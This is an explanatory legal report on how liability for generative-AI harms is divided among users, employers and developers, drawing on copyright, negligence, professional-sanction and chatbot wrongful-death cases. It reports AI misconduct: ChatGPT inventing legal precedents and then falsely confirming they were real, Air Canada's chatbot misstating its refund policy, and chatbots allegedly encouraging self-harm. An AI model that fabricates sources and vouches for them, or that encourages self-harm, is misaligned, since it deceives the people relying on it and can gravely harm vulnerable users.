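Both courts held the AI company responsible mainly because of the training data, but their reasoning would lead to different results in other cases. In London, it mattered that no user wanted the watermark. In Munich, users wanted the lyrics they got, but the court still held OpenAI responsible because the users had supplied only a title and the model had supplied the words.

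If a user asks an image generator for a well-known cartoon character by name, the English judge's remarks suggest that the user might be responsible, because the user wants the infringing picture. Under the Munich reasoning, the company made the copy, because the prompt names the character but does not contain the drawing. The Munich approach is the better way to decide who made a copy, since someone who asks a shop for a pirated film wants the film but has not copied it. The user's intent matters more for blame, since deliberately seeking out a pirated work is wrong whoever made the copy.

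No user was a defendant in either case, so neither court decided whether a user could be liable alongside the company. In Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, lawyers at Slaughter and May expect copyright owners to argue that the English court's reasoning also covers outputs that infringe copyright. They note that the court left room to hold responsible users who deliberately try to generate infringing outputs.

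The European Union's highest court may settle this question for EU member states. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the court suggested in November 2026 that Google could be liable for responses from its Gemini chatbot that infringe copyright. The court often follows its advisers but does not have to.

### The American route

American courts also ask who made the copy, but the answer matters more there. Someone who copies, distributes or publicly displays a protected work without permission is directly liable for infringement, even if they did not know the work was protected. A company that helps someone else infringe faces only secondary liability, which is now much harder to prove.

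Many courts require volitional conduct for direct infringement, meaning that the defendant must have done something that caused the copying, beyond running a system that other people used to copy. The rule goes back to *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), where a court declined to hold an internet access provider directly liable for copies its computers automatically made of a subscriber's posts. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let its customers record programmes on its servers. A federal appeals court held that the customer who pressed the button, not the company, made the copy.

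An AI company can argue that the user makes the copy by pressing the button. Copyright owners have a good reply in Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), which compared a copy shop with a video-on-demand service. Both respond automatically to their customers, but the copy shop's customers choose what to copy, while the video service chooses which films to offer. A chatbot that reproduces song lyrics resembles the video service because its user didn't supply them, although nobody at the company decided to offer those particular lyrics to the public. When a simple prompt is enough to produce a whole song, the copyright owner has the stronger argument, because the words can only have come from the company's side. When users paste in the work and ask for a lightly altered version, the chatbot is much more like the copy shop.

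If the user is the direct infringer, the copyright owner can try to hold the company liable for contributing to the infringement. The Supreme Court restricted this route in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* on 25 March 2026. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because its subscribers were sharing pirated music. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a provider is now liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. The copyright owner must show that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers were infringing is not enough, according to an analysis by the law firm Knobbe Martens that also mentions possible consequences for generative AI services.

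All the justices agreed that Cox should win, but they disagreed on the rule. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued for keeping an older test under which a company could be liable for materially contributing to infringement, according to *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a notice from AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers that had supported that position. Cox won partly because internet access has many lawful uses. A general-purpose chatbot also has many lawful uses, and a company that sells one without advertising it as a way to get free lyrics will rarely be liable under the majority's test.

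*Cox* did not rule on vicarious liability, the other kind of secondary liability, under which a company is liable for infringement that it profits from and has the right and ability to stop. A lower court had already rejected that claim against Cox, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The claim may be stronger against AI companies, because a company like Stability can check each prompt and each image before the user sees the image, while Cox only carried its subscribers' traffic.

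American judges had begun to consider outputs before *Cox*, mostly when AI companies asked them to dismiss claims at an early stage. In April 2025 a federal judge in New York let the *New York Times* and other newspapers pursue a claim of contributory infringement against OpenAI and Microsoft, because the newspapers had plausibly alleged that the companies knew, or had reason to know, that users were obtaining infringing text. After *Cox*, that kind of knowledge is no longer enough. OpenAI complained in the New York case that the *Times* had obtained its examples through deceptive prompts, and it made a similar complaint in Munich.

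In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers sued the developer of the Claude chatbot over lyrics. In March 2025 a judge in California dismissed their secondary claims, mainly because the publishers had pointed to outputs prompted by their own investigators and had not identified users who had infringed. A publisher's own investigator does not infringe the publisher's copyright, so the outputs an investigator collects can show what a model can copy but cannot prove that any user infringed. A revised version of the claims survived in October 2025.

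The US Copyright Office announced that its report on AI would cover the allocation of liability. Part 3, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025, discusses whether copying works to train a model is infringement, when fair use excuses it and how licensing might work. It recognises that outputs can infringe but does not divide liability for them between users and AI companies.

### Whether authorship can decide who is to blame

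A court could perhaps adapt the Copyright Office's element-by-element method for authorship and hold each party responsible for the elements it determined. Some of the same evidence would bear on both authorship and infringement. OpenAI told the Munich court that users steer creation through their prompts, which is much the same claim Jason Allen makes in seeking copyright in the picture he prompted from Midjourney. If prompts gave users that much control, they would have a good case for authorship and a weak excuse when the output infringed. The Copyright Office's view that prompts leave the expression to the machine fits better with the rulings against the AI companies.

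But the method fails as soon as someone publishes the output. Suppose a designer types "cheerful cartoon fox" into an image generator and puts the result on a client's cereal box, and the fox turns out to be a close copy of one from a children's book. The designer did not determine what the fox looks like and so is not its author. The designer and the client have still reproduced and distributed the illustrator's fox, which is enough for direct infringement. Copyright law does not require an infringer to be an author, so a bookshop that sells pirated novels also infringes.

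Making blame follow authorship would also mean that nobody answers for the parts of a work that a machine determined, because those parts have no author. They are the parts most likely to contain copied material that the user did not recognise.

In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023), Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp, Sven Nyholm and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in ethics. People who use a language model to write something good may deserve less credit than if they had written it themselves, but they can still deserve blame for using one to write something harmful. For example, someone who prompts a model for a moving eulogy has shown little skill as a writer, but someone who posts a model's medical advice without checking it can be fully to blame if a reader follows it and falls ill.

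The asymmetry arises because credit and blame have different conditions. People usually earn credit for an achievement through skill, effort or talent, and the model has replaced much of that. They can be blamed for carelessness, which requires no skill. For example, it takes years to learn to operate well, but anyone can leave a scalpel where a child will find it. Using a model can therefore remove the grounds for credit but not the grounds for blame. Psychologists have since tested whether ordinary people judge users this way.

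There is a case for using one standard for authorship and liability, so that a person with too little control over an output to be its author would also have too little to be liable for it. If the machine's contribution is large enough to deny users credit for a good picture, it seems unfair to ignore that contribution when the picture infringes. Users would bear the legal risk of outputs they don't own. A double standard also lets companies present the user as the creator when someone sues and the model as the creator when they advertise it.

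This argument is right that courts should not describe the same control differently depending on who benefits, but it treats making an output and publishing it as one act. The designer had little control over how the fox looked but complete control over whether it went on the cereal box. Under a single standard, that people answer for what they control, the designer gets little credit for the drawing but is responsible for the decision to print it. That standard also explains why the Munich court could hold OpenAI responsible for producing the lyrics without clearing a user who then printed them on a T-shirt.

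The standard does not explain all of copyright law. If the fox came from a book that had been out of print for decades, and the designer had searched for similar pictures and found none, few people would blame the designer. American law may still impose liability, because infringement doesn't depend on knowledge. In 1976 a court found that George Harrison had infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine" by subconsciously copying it in "My Sweet Lord". But Harrison had heard the earlier song. The designer had never seen the book, and would have to argue that the book's presence in the training data does not count as the designer's own access to it. Some AI companies promise by contract to cover such claims for their business customers.

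If the designer won, the illustrator would have to make a claim against the AI company. The company would argue that the designer generated the copy, and if that defence also succeeded, nobody would be liable to the illustrator for it.

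## When users and their employers are at fault

Most people harmed by joint human and AI work, unlike copyright owners, have to show that a user was careless, so their claims depend on what a careful person would have done with the tool. Using a machine does not lower the standard. Selbst (2020) explains in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that courts treat a doctor who relies on a tool to choose a drug like any other doctor, and expect the doctor to understand the tool well enough to use it safely. Otherwise professionals could avoid their duties to patients and clients by using more advanced tools.

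### When a careful user checks

American courts often describe reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under it, skipping a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the formula to people who oversee AI systems, but acknowledges that some scholars prefer non-economic accounts of negligence.

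Suppose that in the clinic case, comparing the dose in a draft with the doctor's prescription takes a minute, or $1 of wages. If one draft in 10,000 contains an error that would cost a patient $1,000,000, the expected loss per draft is $100, and skipping the check is careless. It is still careless at one in 100,000, where the expected loss is $10. At one in ten million, the expected loss is ten cents, and the formula no longer requires the check. If the check catches only half the errors, it is worth half as much.

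Jurors rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows why a known error rate matters. A user who learns that a tool makes more mistakes than expected has to check more. *AI Tort Liability* (MacKenzie, 2025), a retired American judge's defence of ordinary negligence law, gives the example of a user who ignores warnings and relies on AI for a task that needs professional judgement. A general warning under every answer that the chatbot can make mistakes gives a user a reason to check, without helping them decide what to check. But if the vendor had warned the clinic that its tool sometimes misplaced decimal points, a nurse who knew of the warning and didn't check the decimal point would have almost no defence.

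Users can also be partly responsible for harm they suffer themselves if they were careless. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives an example under English law, in which a driver follows a route planned by an AI system, knowing that the route is hazardous and that a safer one exists. A court would probably reduce the driver's damages.

### What professionals owe

In England, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same and their view withstands logical analysis. This is the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 hospital case. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) keeps that test for professionals who use AI. It is a statement of English law written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, and does not bind judges.

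*UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co's reading of the taskforce's statement for medical cases, explains that the court would hear expert evidence on what a reasonable professional would have done in the same task and situation. A clinician who does not understand the tool will struggle to show reasonable care. According to Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the statement expects lawyers to investigate a system before using it for clients, test it on the kind of task they have in mind and review its output. Telling the client about the AI does not excuse careless work.

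Professionals can also be careless by not using a tool. Mandagere gives the example of a solicitor who has a huge number of documents to review but never suggests AI-assisted review to the client. Clyde & Co describes a radiologist who ignores a system that is good at finding tumours. A radiologist might therefore have to both use the system and doubt it, and only the practice of other radiologists can show how much doubt is enough.

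Clyde & Co advises clinicians to record why they used a chatbot, what prompt they gave it and why they agreed with the answer. These records are partly for the clinicians' own protection. Mandagere explains that when a defendant's breach has made something hard to prove, English judges may view the victim's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The taskforce suggests that judges could do the same where a professional should have recorded a decision to trust an AI output but did not.

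### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. When Avianca argued that he had sued too late, one of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for helpful precedents, and it invented several. A colleague signed the brief citing these cases without checking them. Pearson's *Whodunit?* quotes Schwartz as telling the court that he "just never could imagine that ChatGPT would fabricate cases". He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. This was a poor check, because whatever led ChatGPT to invent the cases could easily lead it to confirm them.

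In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to the judges named on the invented opinions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, mainly because they stood by the cases after Avianca and the court questioned them.

In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), by contrast, a lawyer who filed invented cases was not sanctioned, because the judge found he had not acted in bad faith. His client, Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, had got the cases from Google's Bard chatbot, and the lawyer filed them unchecked. The judge called the lawyer's conduct negligent, "perhaps even grossly negligent". Federal judges in New York generally need to find bad faith before they sanction a lawyer on their own initiative, whatever tool the lawyer used. That rule explains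 the outcome better than Pearson's suggestion that judges may go easy on careless AI users. A client suing the same lawyer for malpractice would have to prove only carelessness.

By 2025 judges were less patient. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal judge in Wyoming fined a lawyer $3,000 and removed him from the case for citing cases that his firm's AI tool had made up. Two colleagues who had signed the filing without checking it paid $1,000 each. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not an effective deterrent. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not punish their firm, which had taken reasonable steps to prevent such filings.

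In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), which covered two cases, England's High Court warned that lawyers who cite fake authorities risk referral to their regulator and, in serious cases, contempt proceedings. A solicitor in one of the cases had relied on his client's legal research. In February 2026 a US federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and said that ignorance of the risks of using AI was no longer an excuse.

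*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) adds a technical reason for refusing the excuse. It traces fabrication to a model's architecture and the text it receives, which makes fabrication a predictable fault. Even without this analysis, the publicity around *Mata* was enough to warn lawyers. These rulings are also easy cases for the reasonable user test, because looking up a case takes little effort and settles whether it exists, and the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its content whoever or whatever drafted it.

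### Errors that a careful user cannot see

Selbst is concerned with errors that users could not detect even by paying attention. He distinguishes AI that replicates human abilities from AI that exceeds them. A car's vision system belongs to the first group, because anyone watching can tell whether it has mistaken a bus for a dog. Many tools that advise doctors, investors and security staff belong to the second. They are useful because they find patterns people cannot, so the user often cannot tell an insightful suggestion from a mistaken one. If software suggests a rare disease that the doctor had not considered, the doctor accepts or rejects the suggestion largely on faith.

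This is a problem for negligence because a duty of care makes sense only if some degree of care would have prevented the harm. The doctor may have been careless in adopting the tool. But if adopting it was reasonable, say because it makes fewer mistakes than doctors, then missing an error that no human could detect was reasonable too. Courts could hold the doctor liable anyway, but that would in effect be strict liability. Selbst expects them to prefer no liability.

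Suppose doctors working alone misdiagnose 100 patients in every 10,000, and 40 of those errors are careless. With an AI tool, they misdiagnose 50, none of them carelessly. Half as many patients are harmed, but the number who have a negligence claim falls from 40 to zero.

Selbst accepts that harm from a wrong diagnosis is foreseeable in the ordinary legal sense, but the doctor cannot foresee which diagnosis will be wrong.

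His second worry is attention. Some hospital software warns about drug interactions so often that doctors stop reading the warnings, and it also records every warning they ignored. Drivers of partly automated cars have to take over within seconds after long stretches of doing nothing, and there is good evidence that people are bad at this. Judges could require unusual vigilance, which would discourage people from using such systems, or accept what an average person can manage, which would leave more victims without compensation.

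### Replies to Selbst

People can spot some errors when a system is built to show what drives its predictions. Selbst describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern was real, probably because those patients noticed symptoms early and got emergency treatment, but acting on it would have been dangerous. The researchers could spot the link because they had built the model to be interpretable, and a doctor who followed it could be negligent. If the model had instead linked pneumonia to skin cancer, the doctor would not have noticed a problem.

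Experience could also give users a feel for an AI system's errors, as it did for staff at Duke's hospitals who used a system that detects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Selbst doubts that courts can count on users learning this way, because companies keep their systems' failures secret, the same tool may behave differently in different hospitals, and the technology changes faster than the law.

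Others think Selbst overstates how new the problem is. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that tort law needs only targeted refinements, and compares uncertainty about what an AI system caused to the familiar uncertainty about whether a medical treatment would have worked. MacKenzie argues that courts can examine what people failed to do without working out the system's internal steps. Both points answer the complaint that AI is too opaque for courts, but they don't fully answer Selbst, whose difficult cases are those in which nobody failed to do anything they should have done.

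Htin's reply is better because it looks for the failure in the deployer's conduct. Htin agrees that if a tool finds tumours invisible to people, the burden of checking it approaches infinity, but the deployer chose to have a person oversee it. Htin proposes that a deployer is negligent if it appoints an overseer without providing the means to oversee, such as displays of the system's uncertainty and training in how it fails. The deployer might also have to slow people down, for example by having a judge write out reasons before seeing a risk score. These duties would catch many cases of inattention, but they would not help a patient whose hospital met them all and still missed the error.

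The strength of Selbst's argument also depends on the kind of AI people use. He wrote in 2020, mostly about systems that predict. Much of the harm in this report comes from systems that write, and a person can check a citation or a dose against a source. His argument is strong for an AI diagnosis that no doctor could have reached but weak for *Mata*.

### When end users should be liable

Pearson, a law student writing in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, proposes protecting end users from liability for mere negligence. A victim would have to prove that the user was reckless, meaning that the user thought of the possible harm and ignored it. Users would lose this protection if they had expertise in AI, had already experienced similar harm from the same model, or had chosen a system obviously designed to be dangerous. When the user is protected, liability would pass to the company that brought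 the system to market. Pearson imagines an elderly blogger who unknowingly publishes a defamatory story that an AI tool made up, and argues that ordinary people cannot guard against a technology that its makers do not fully understand.

The blogger is a sympathetic case, but the proposal also covers much less sympathetic ones. It would protect a user who never thinks about the risk more than one who thinks about it and misjudges it. Public ignorance is also becoming a weaker excuse. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) accepts that users may struggle to foresee what an AI agent will do, since it may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, but predicts that negligence will matter more as the dangers become common knowledge.

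*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, uses an economic model to compare making developers liable with making operators liable. In the model, operator liability can be desirable only if it leads operators to monitor the system. This supports holding a lawyer liable for citing a case the AI invented, because the threat of liability gives the lawyer a reason to look the case up, but it does not support holding a doctor liable for an error that no monitoring would have caught.

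### How employers answer for their staff

An employer that is vicariously liable for an employee's carelessness usually remains liable even if the employee broke its rules. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had forbidden its drivers to race rival buses, but it was still liable when one did, because he was doing his job, though badly. By the same reasoning, a clinic that banned public chatbots could be liable for a nurse who used one to draft a patient's instructions.

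Employers can also be careless themselves. MacKenzie's list for deployers includes choosing a system unfit for the task, failing to teach staff its limits and letting it run without adequate oversight. Hospitals have long faced such claims. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a hospital that had failed to supervise a patient's care properly.

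Mishcon de Reya reports that an English hospital trust is likely to be liable for harm caused by an AI system, even if allowing its use was not negligent, because the trust cannot hand its duty to patients to anyone else. Mandagere explains that this applies to diagnostic tools because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken on.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

When a company lets an AI system deal with the public directly, there may be no careless employee whose mistake it must answer for, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but linked to a page on the same site saying that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused him a refund and later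 offered a $200 coupon.

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule through the link. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not.

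The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies, and awarded about C$650 in damages. The fault was Air Canada's own failure to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, so the tribunal did not need to find the chatbot careless. The decision does not bind any court, and a better-prepared defendant might have offered evidence of how it had tested the chatbot.

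English lawyers expect a similar approach. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce would look for carelessness in how a chatbot was designed, tested and deployed. The taskforce also thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot on a business's website as speaking for the business. Someone who only passes on text as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about whether it is true, probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy.

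### Whether an AI agent can be an agent in law

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. Principals are liable for much of what their agents do, sometimes even when the principals themselves were not careless. If the law treated AI agents this way, victims would not have to show that a human was careless.

Under current American law, users and their employers cannot shift responsibility to an AI system by calling it their agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A company can still be an agent, and in *Mobley v. Workday* a court let a claim proceed on the theory that a software vendor was the agent of the employers that used its tool.

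The legal scholar Matthew Scherer has proposed adapting the rules of agency to AI. Pearson rejects this proposal because an AI system cannot agree to serve anyone, users often do not know that they are using one, and a company like Google has far more control over its model than the user does. Pearson adds that holding users responsible for every error would require them to anticipate dangers that even developers don't understand. These objections are convincing in the case of the elderly blogger, but less so for a business that chooses an AI agent, gives it access to its accounts and profits from its work. Employers are liable for their staff's mistakes even though they cannot anticipate every one.

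It is harder to decide what would count as a wrong by software, for which its principal would then be responsible. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes that an AI system would be negligent if its injury rate exceeded the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. Suppose that nurses send 8 dangerous doses per 100,000 instructions, AI tools on average send 4, and each group handles half the work. The combined rate is 6, so a tool that sends 7 is negligent and a tool that sends 5 is not. If AI tools handled three-quarters of the work, the combined rate would fall to 5, and the second tool would be at the limit. The standard tightens as the technology improves, but a tool with a low enough injury rate would pass no matter how absurd an individual error was.

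In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) prefers to sort cases by how the person and the agent interacted. Where the agent was purely a tool, the ordinary rules on defects and warnings would apply. Yao distinguishes these cases from collaborative planning, in which user and agent work out a course of action together, and from autonomous drift, drawing on how courts treat people who act in concert. An agent that booked a hotel its user had helped to choose would raise different questions from one that made a purchase nobody had considered.

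Negligence law already covers some of these cases. Mandagere reports that the taskforce compares an autonomous AI system to a child, whose deliberate act usually does not break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm. By this reasoning, a firm that carelessly gave an agent too much freedom could not blame the agent's choices. Agency law would matter most when the firm had been careful.

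### The nurse and the clinic

The nurse who approved the tenfold dose was probably negligent. The danger was serious, comparing the draft with the prescription would have taken little effort, and a competent nurse would have done it. If so, the clinic is vicariously liable.

The answer changes if the clinic gave the nurse 400 drafts to approve in an eight-hour shift, which allows 72 seconds for each, and kept the patient's record in a different system. Few nurses could have checked every draft, and a court might find that this nurse took reasonable care. The patient's best claim would then be against the clinic for its own carelessness in setting up a check that could not work. The nurse and the clinic could both be at fault if the nurse knew that errors were getting through and told nobody.

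Pearson's proposal would protect the nurse unless the nurse had been reckless or one of the exceptions applied, for instance because the same tool had already got a dose wrong while the nurse was responsible for it. It could also weaken the patient's claim against the clinic, since vicarious liability requires an employee to be legally at fault.

Now suppose there is no prescription to check the dose against. The tool calculates a personalised dose from hundreds of measurements, the dose is 15% too high, and no nurse or doctor could have known. If the clinic chose the tool sensibly and trained its staff, an American patient would probably have no negligence claim against the nurse or the clinic, and would have to seek compensation from the companies that built the tool. An English patient of an NHS trust could probably still recover damages from the trust.

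## When developers and vendors are liable

A patient can claim against the companies behind an AI tool even if the nurse and the clinic did nothing wrong. The claim may be for negligence, which concerns the company's conduct, or for product liability, which concerns what it sold, and American plaintiffs usually plead both. Few of these claims have got far. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, an app company's published summary of court filings, found that by 25 October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The best evidence of how the rules will work therefore comes from early rulings and the defences companies have chosen.

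### Carelessness by the company

A victim who never dealt with the vendor can still sue it. American courts once allowed only a product's direct buyer to sue its maker. That changed with *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which a driver who had bought his car from a dealer successfully sued the manufacturer. The patient in the clinic case is in much the same position.

The most detailed ruling on an AI company's duty of care came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after long, intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. Florida law seldom requires anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless they have custody of that person, as a hospital may. Judge Anne Conway found no authority for treating the company as the boy's custodian. In May 2025 she still let the negligence claim proceed, because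 the company had allegedly released an app that created a foreseeable risk it could control. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

Och (2026) notes in *Negligence & AI* that the United States has no single federal standard of care for AI, so plaintiffs may also cite a company's internal policies and public commitments as the standard it should have met. If the clinic's vendor had announced that doctors test every release, and none had tested this one, the patient's lawyer would certainly cite the announcement. Och advises companies to write policies they actually follow.

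### Defective design and missing warnings

Product liability began as a response to mass production (Sharkey, 2024, *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). A bottle with a hairline fracture that explodes in a customer's hand has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from the maker's specification. The maker is liable no matter how careful it was. A design defect is a fault in the specification itself, so every copy has it. Most American courts decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its benefits, and some require the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn about a danger that users would not notice.

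A model that multiplies a dose by ten has probably worked as its developer built it, since every customer gets the same model. The patient would have to argue that the design was bad or a warning was missing. Both arguments depend on what was reasonable, so product liability for AI is less strict than its reputation suggests. It still helps the patient, because the argument is about the tool and nobody has to identify a careless engineer.

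Suppose the vendor's customers generate a million drafts a year and ten of them contain a tenfold error. Nurses catch eight, and the other two each cause a loss of $1,000,000. Automatically comparing each draft with the prescription would cost the vendor $200,000 a year and catch nine errors in ten. If it caught them independently of the nurses, the expected loss would fall from $2,000,000 to $200,000 a year. The design without the comparison is therefore hard to defend, even though nurses catch most of the errors.

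Under the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law, makers should generally adopt a safer design, if one is reasonable, rather than rely on a warning that leaves significant risk in place. Makers may also have to warn customers about dangers they discover after the sale. Sharkey compares AI companies to drug manufacturers, which learn about some side effects only when many more people start taking a drug. On this view, a developer cannot ignore what users report after release, even if it tested its model beforehand.

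### Whether AI output is a product

Product liability helps a victim only if the AI system is a product. Courts traditionally applied it only to physical goods and judged services, such as a doctor's or an accountant's, under a negligence standard. They have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia and needed liver transplants, but a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a chart is a technical tool, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. It also suggested that software might be a product when it fails to do what its designers intended.

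A tool that drafts dosing instructions is more like the chart, while a chatbot that discusses mushrooms is more like the encyclopedia. Judge Conway drew a similar line inside a single app in *Garcia*. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check ages or to let users report problems, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. This line is hard to apply to language models. Garcia also complained that the developers had given the characters human mannerisms, a design choice that shows only in the characters' words.

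Courts have disagreed about social media in the same way. In 2023 a California state judge held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them continue. The same year, a federal judge in California held that some of the platforms' features could support product liability claims.

Sharkey would drop the requirement that a product be physical and treat AI as a product because it can cause grave harm on a massive scale. This fits the purpose of product liability, which developed around cars and factory goods. But scale is an odd test for an individual claim, because a tool that only three clinics use can injure a patient as badly as one that every hospital uses.

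The companies also argue that the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech. Judge Conway said she was not prepared to accept this argument "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman is sceptical of the ruling and expects it to encourage more suits, which may either give plaintiffs false hope or let their lawyers overwhelm the AI industry.

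### Where the chatbot suits stand

The parties in *Garcia* told the court in January 2026, before any trial, that they had agreed to settle. In October, Garcia and other families permanently dropped their cases, so no court decided whether the app caused any death or whether its output was speech. The settlement terms are not on the court's docket. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that it wants to sell itself under the court's supervision. Kentucky's attorney general has also sued the company, and *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes newly unredacted allegations that its chatbots told users to starve themselves.

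OpenAI now faces most of the litigation. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, alleged that ChatGPT had guided him through tying a noose and offered to help him write a suicide note. A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused in April to pause the case while a state court deals with the mother's death.

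Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that the company promised safety it did not provide, especially for children. This kind of consumer protection claim concerns what the company told the public, so a state may be able to win it without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death.

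### How the companies blame the user

OpenAI's response to the Raines' lawsuit shows what these defendants are likely to argue. The company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reports that OpenAI said Adam had suicidal thoughts years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had described people in his life ignoring him. Futurism reports that OpenAI also attributed the harm in its filing to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", and accused him of breaking its terms of service by using the chatbot while underage. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

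Misuse is a strong defence only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Just as a chair maker should expect people to stand on chairs, OpenAI should expect teenagers to ignore an age limit in the terms of service. If the app has no effective age check, their use of it also supports the argument that the design was defective. The defence is stronger when a user works hard to defeat a safeguard, because the company can point to a precaution it took. But if a trick for getting round the safeguard is well known, the company will have to explain why it still works.

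A company can also argue that somebody else's later act broke the chain of causation between its product and the harm. Courts reject this argument when the later act was something the company should have guarded against. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), a turbine maker had to warn sailors about asbestos in parts that others had added. Sharkey infers that the maker of an image generator might have to act if it learns that people are training its model further on images of child abuse. The case only partly supports this inference, because the Supreme Court's rule covers products that require the dangerous part, and an image generator doesn't require abusive images. The maker's knowledge is a better reason to require it to act.

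Warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely named the radio host Mark Walters as a party. OpenAI argued that the journalist knew the answer was false and that its terms warned users about invented facts, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 (Bar and Bench, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, 2025). The ruling is a weak precedent for injury cases. Defamation depends on whether a reader would take a statement as fact, which a warning directly affects, but a warning that a chatbot makes mistakes does much less to protect a teenager in a crisis.

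*Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* (Wu, 2026) argues that liability for AI should generally require fault, a position that usually favours companies. But it also argues that providers should not automatically escape or reduce their liability when a user's conduct directly caused the harm. Juries can blame both the user and the provider, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a crash involving a driver-assistance system.

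### What AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The law makes little difference in the Raine case, where OpenAI blames people and earlier events. It would matter more when an AI agent acts without instructions and there is no user to blame.

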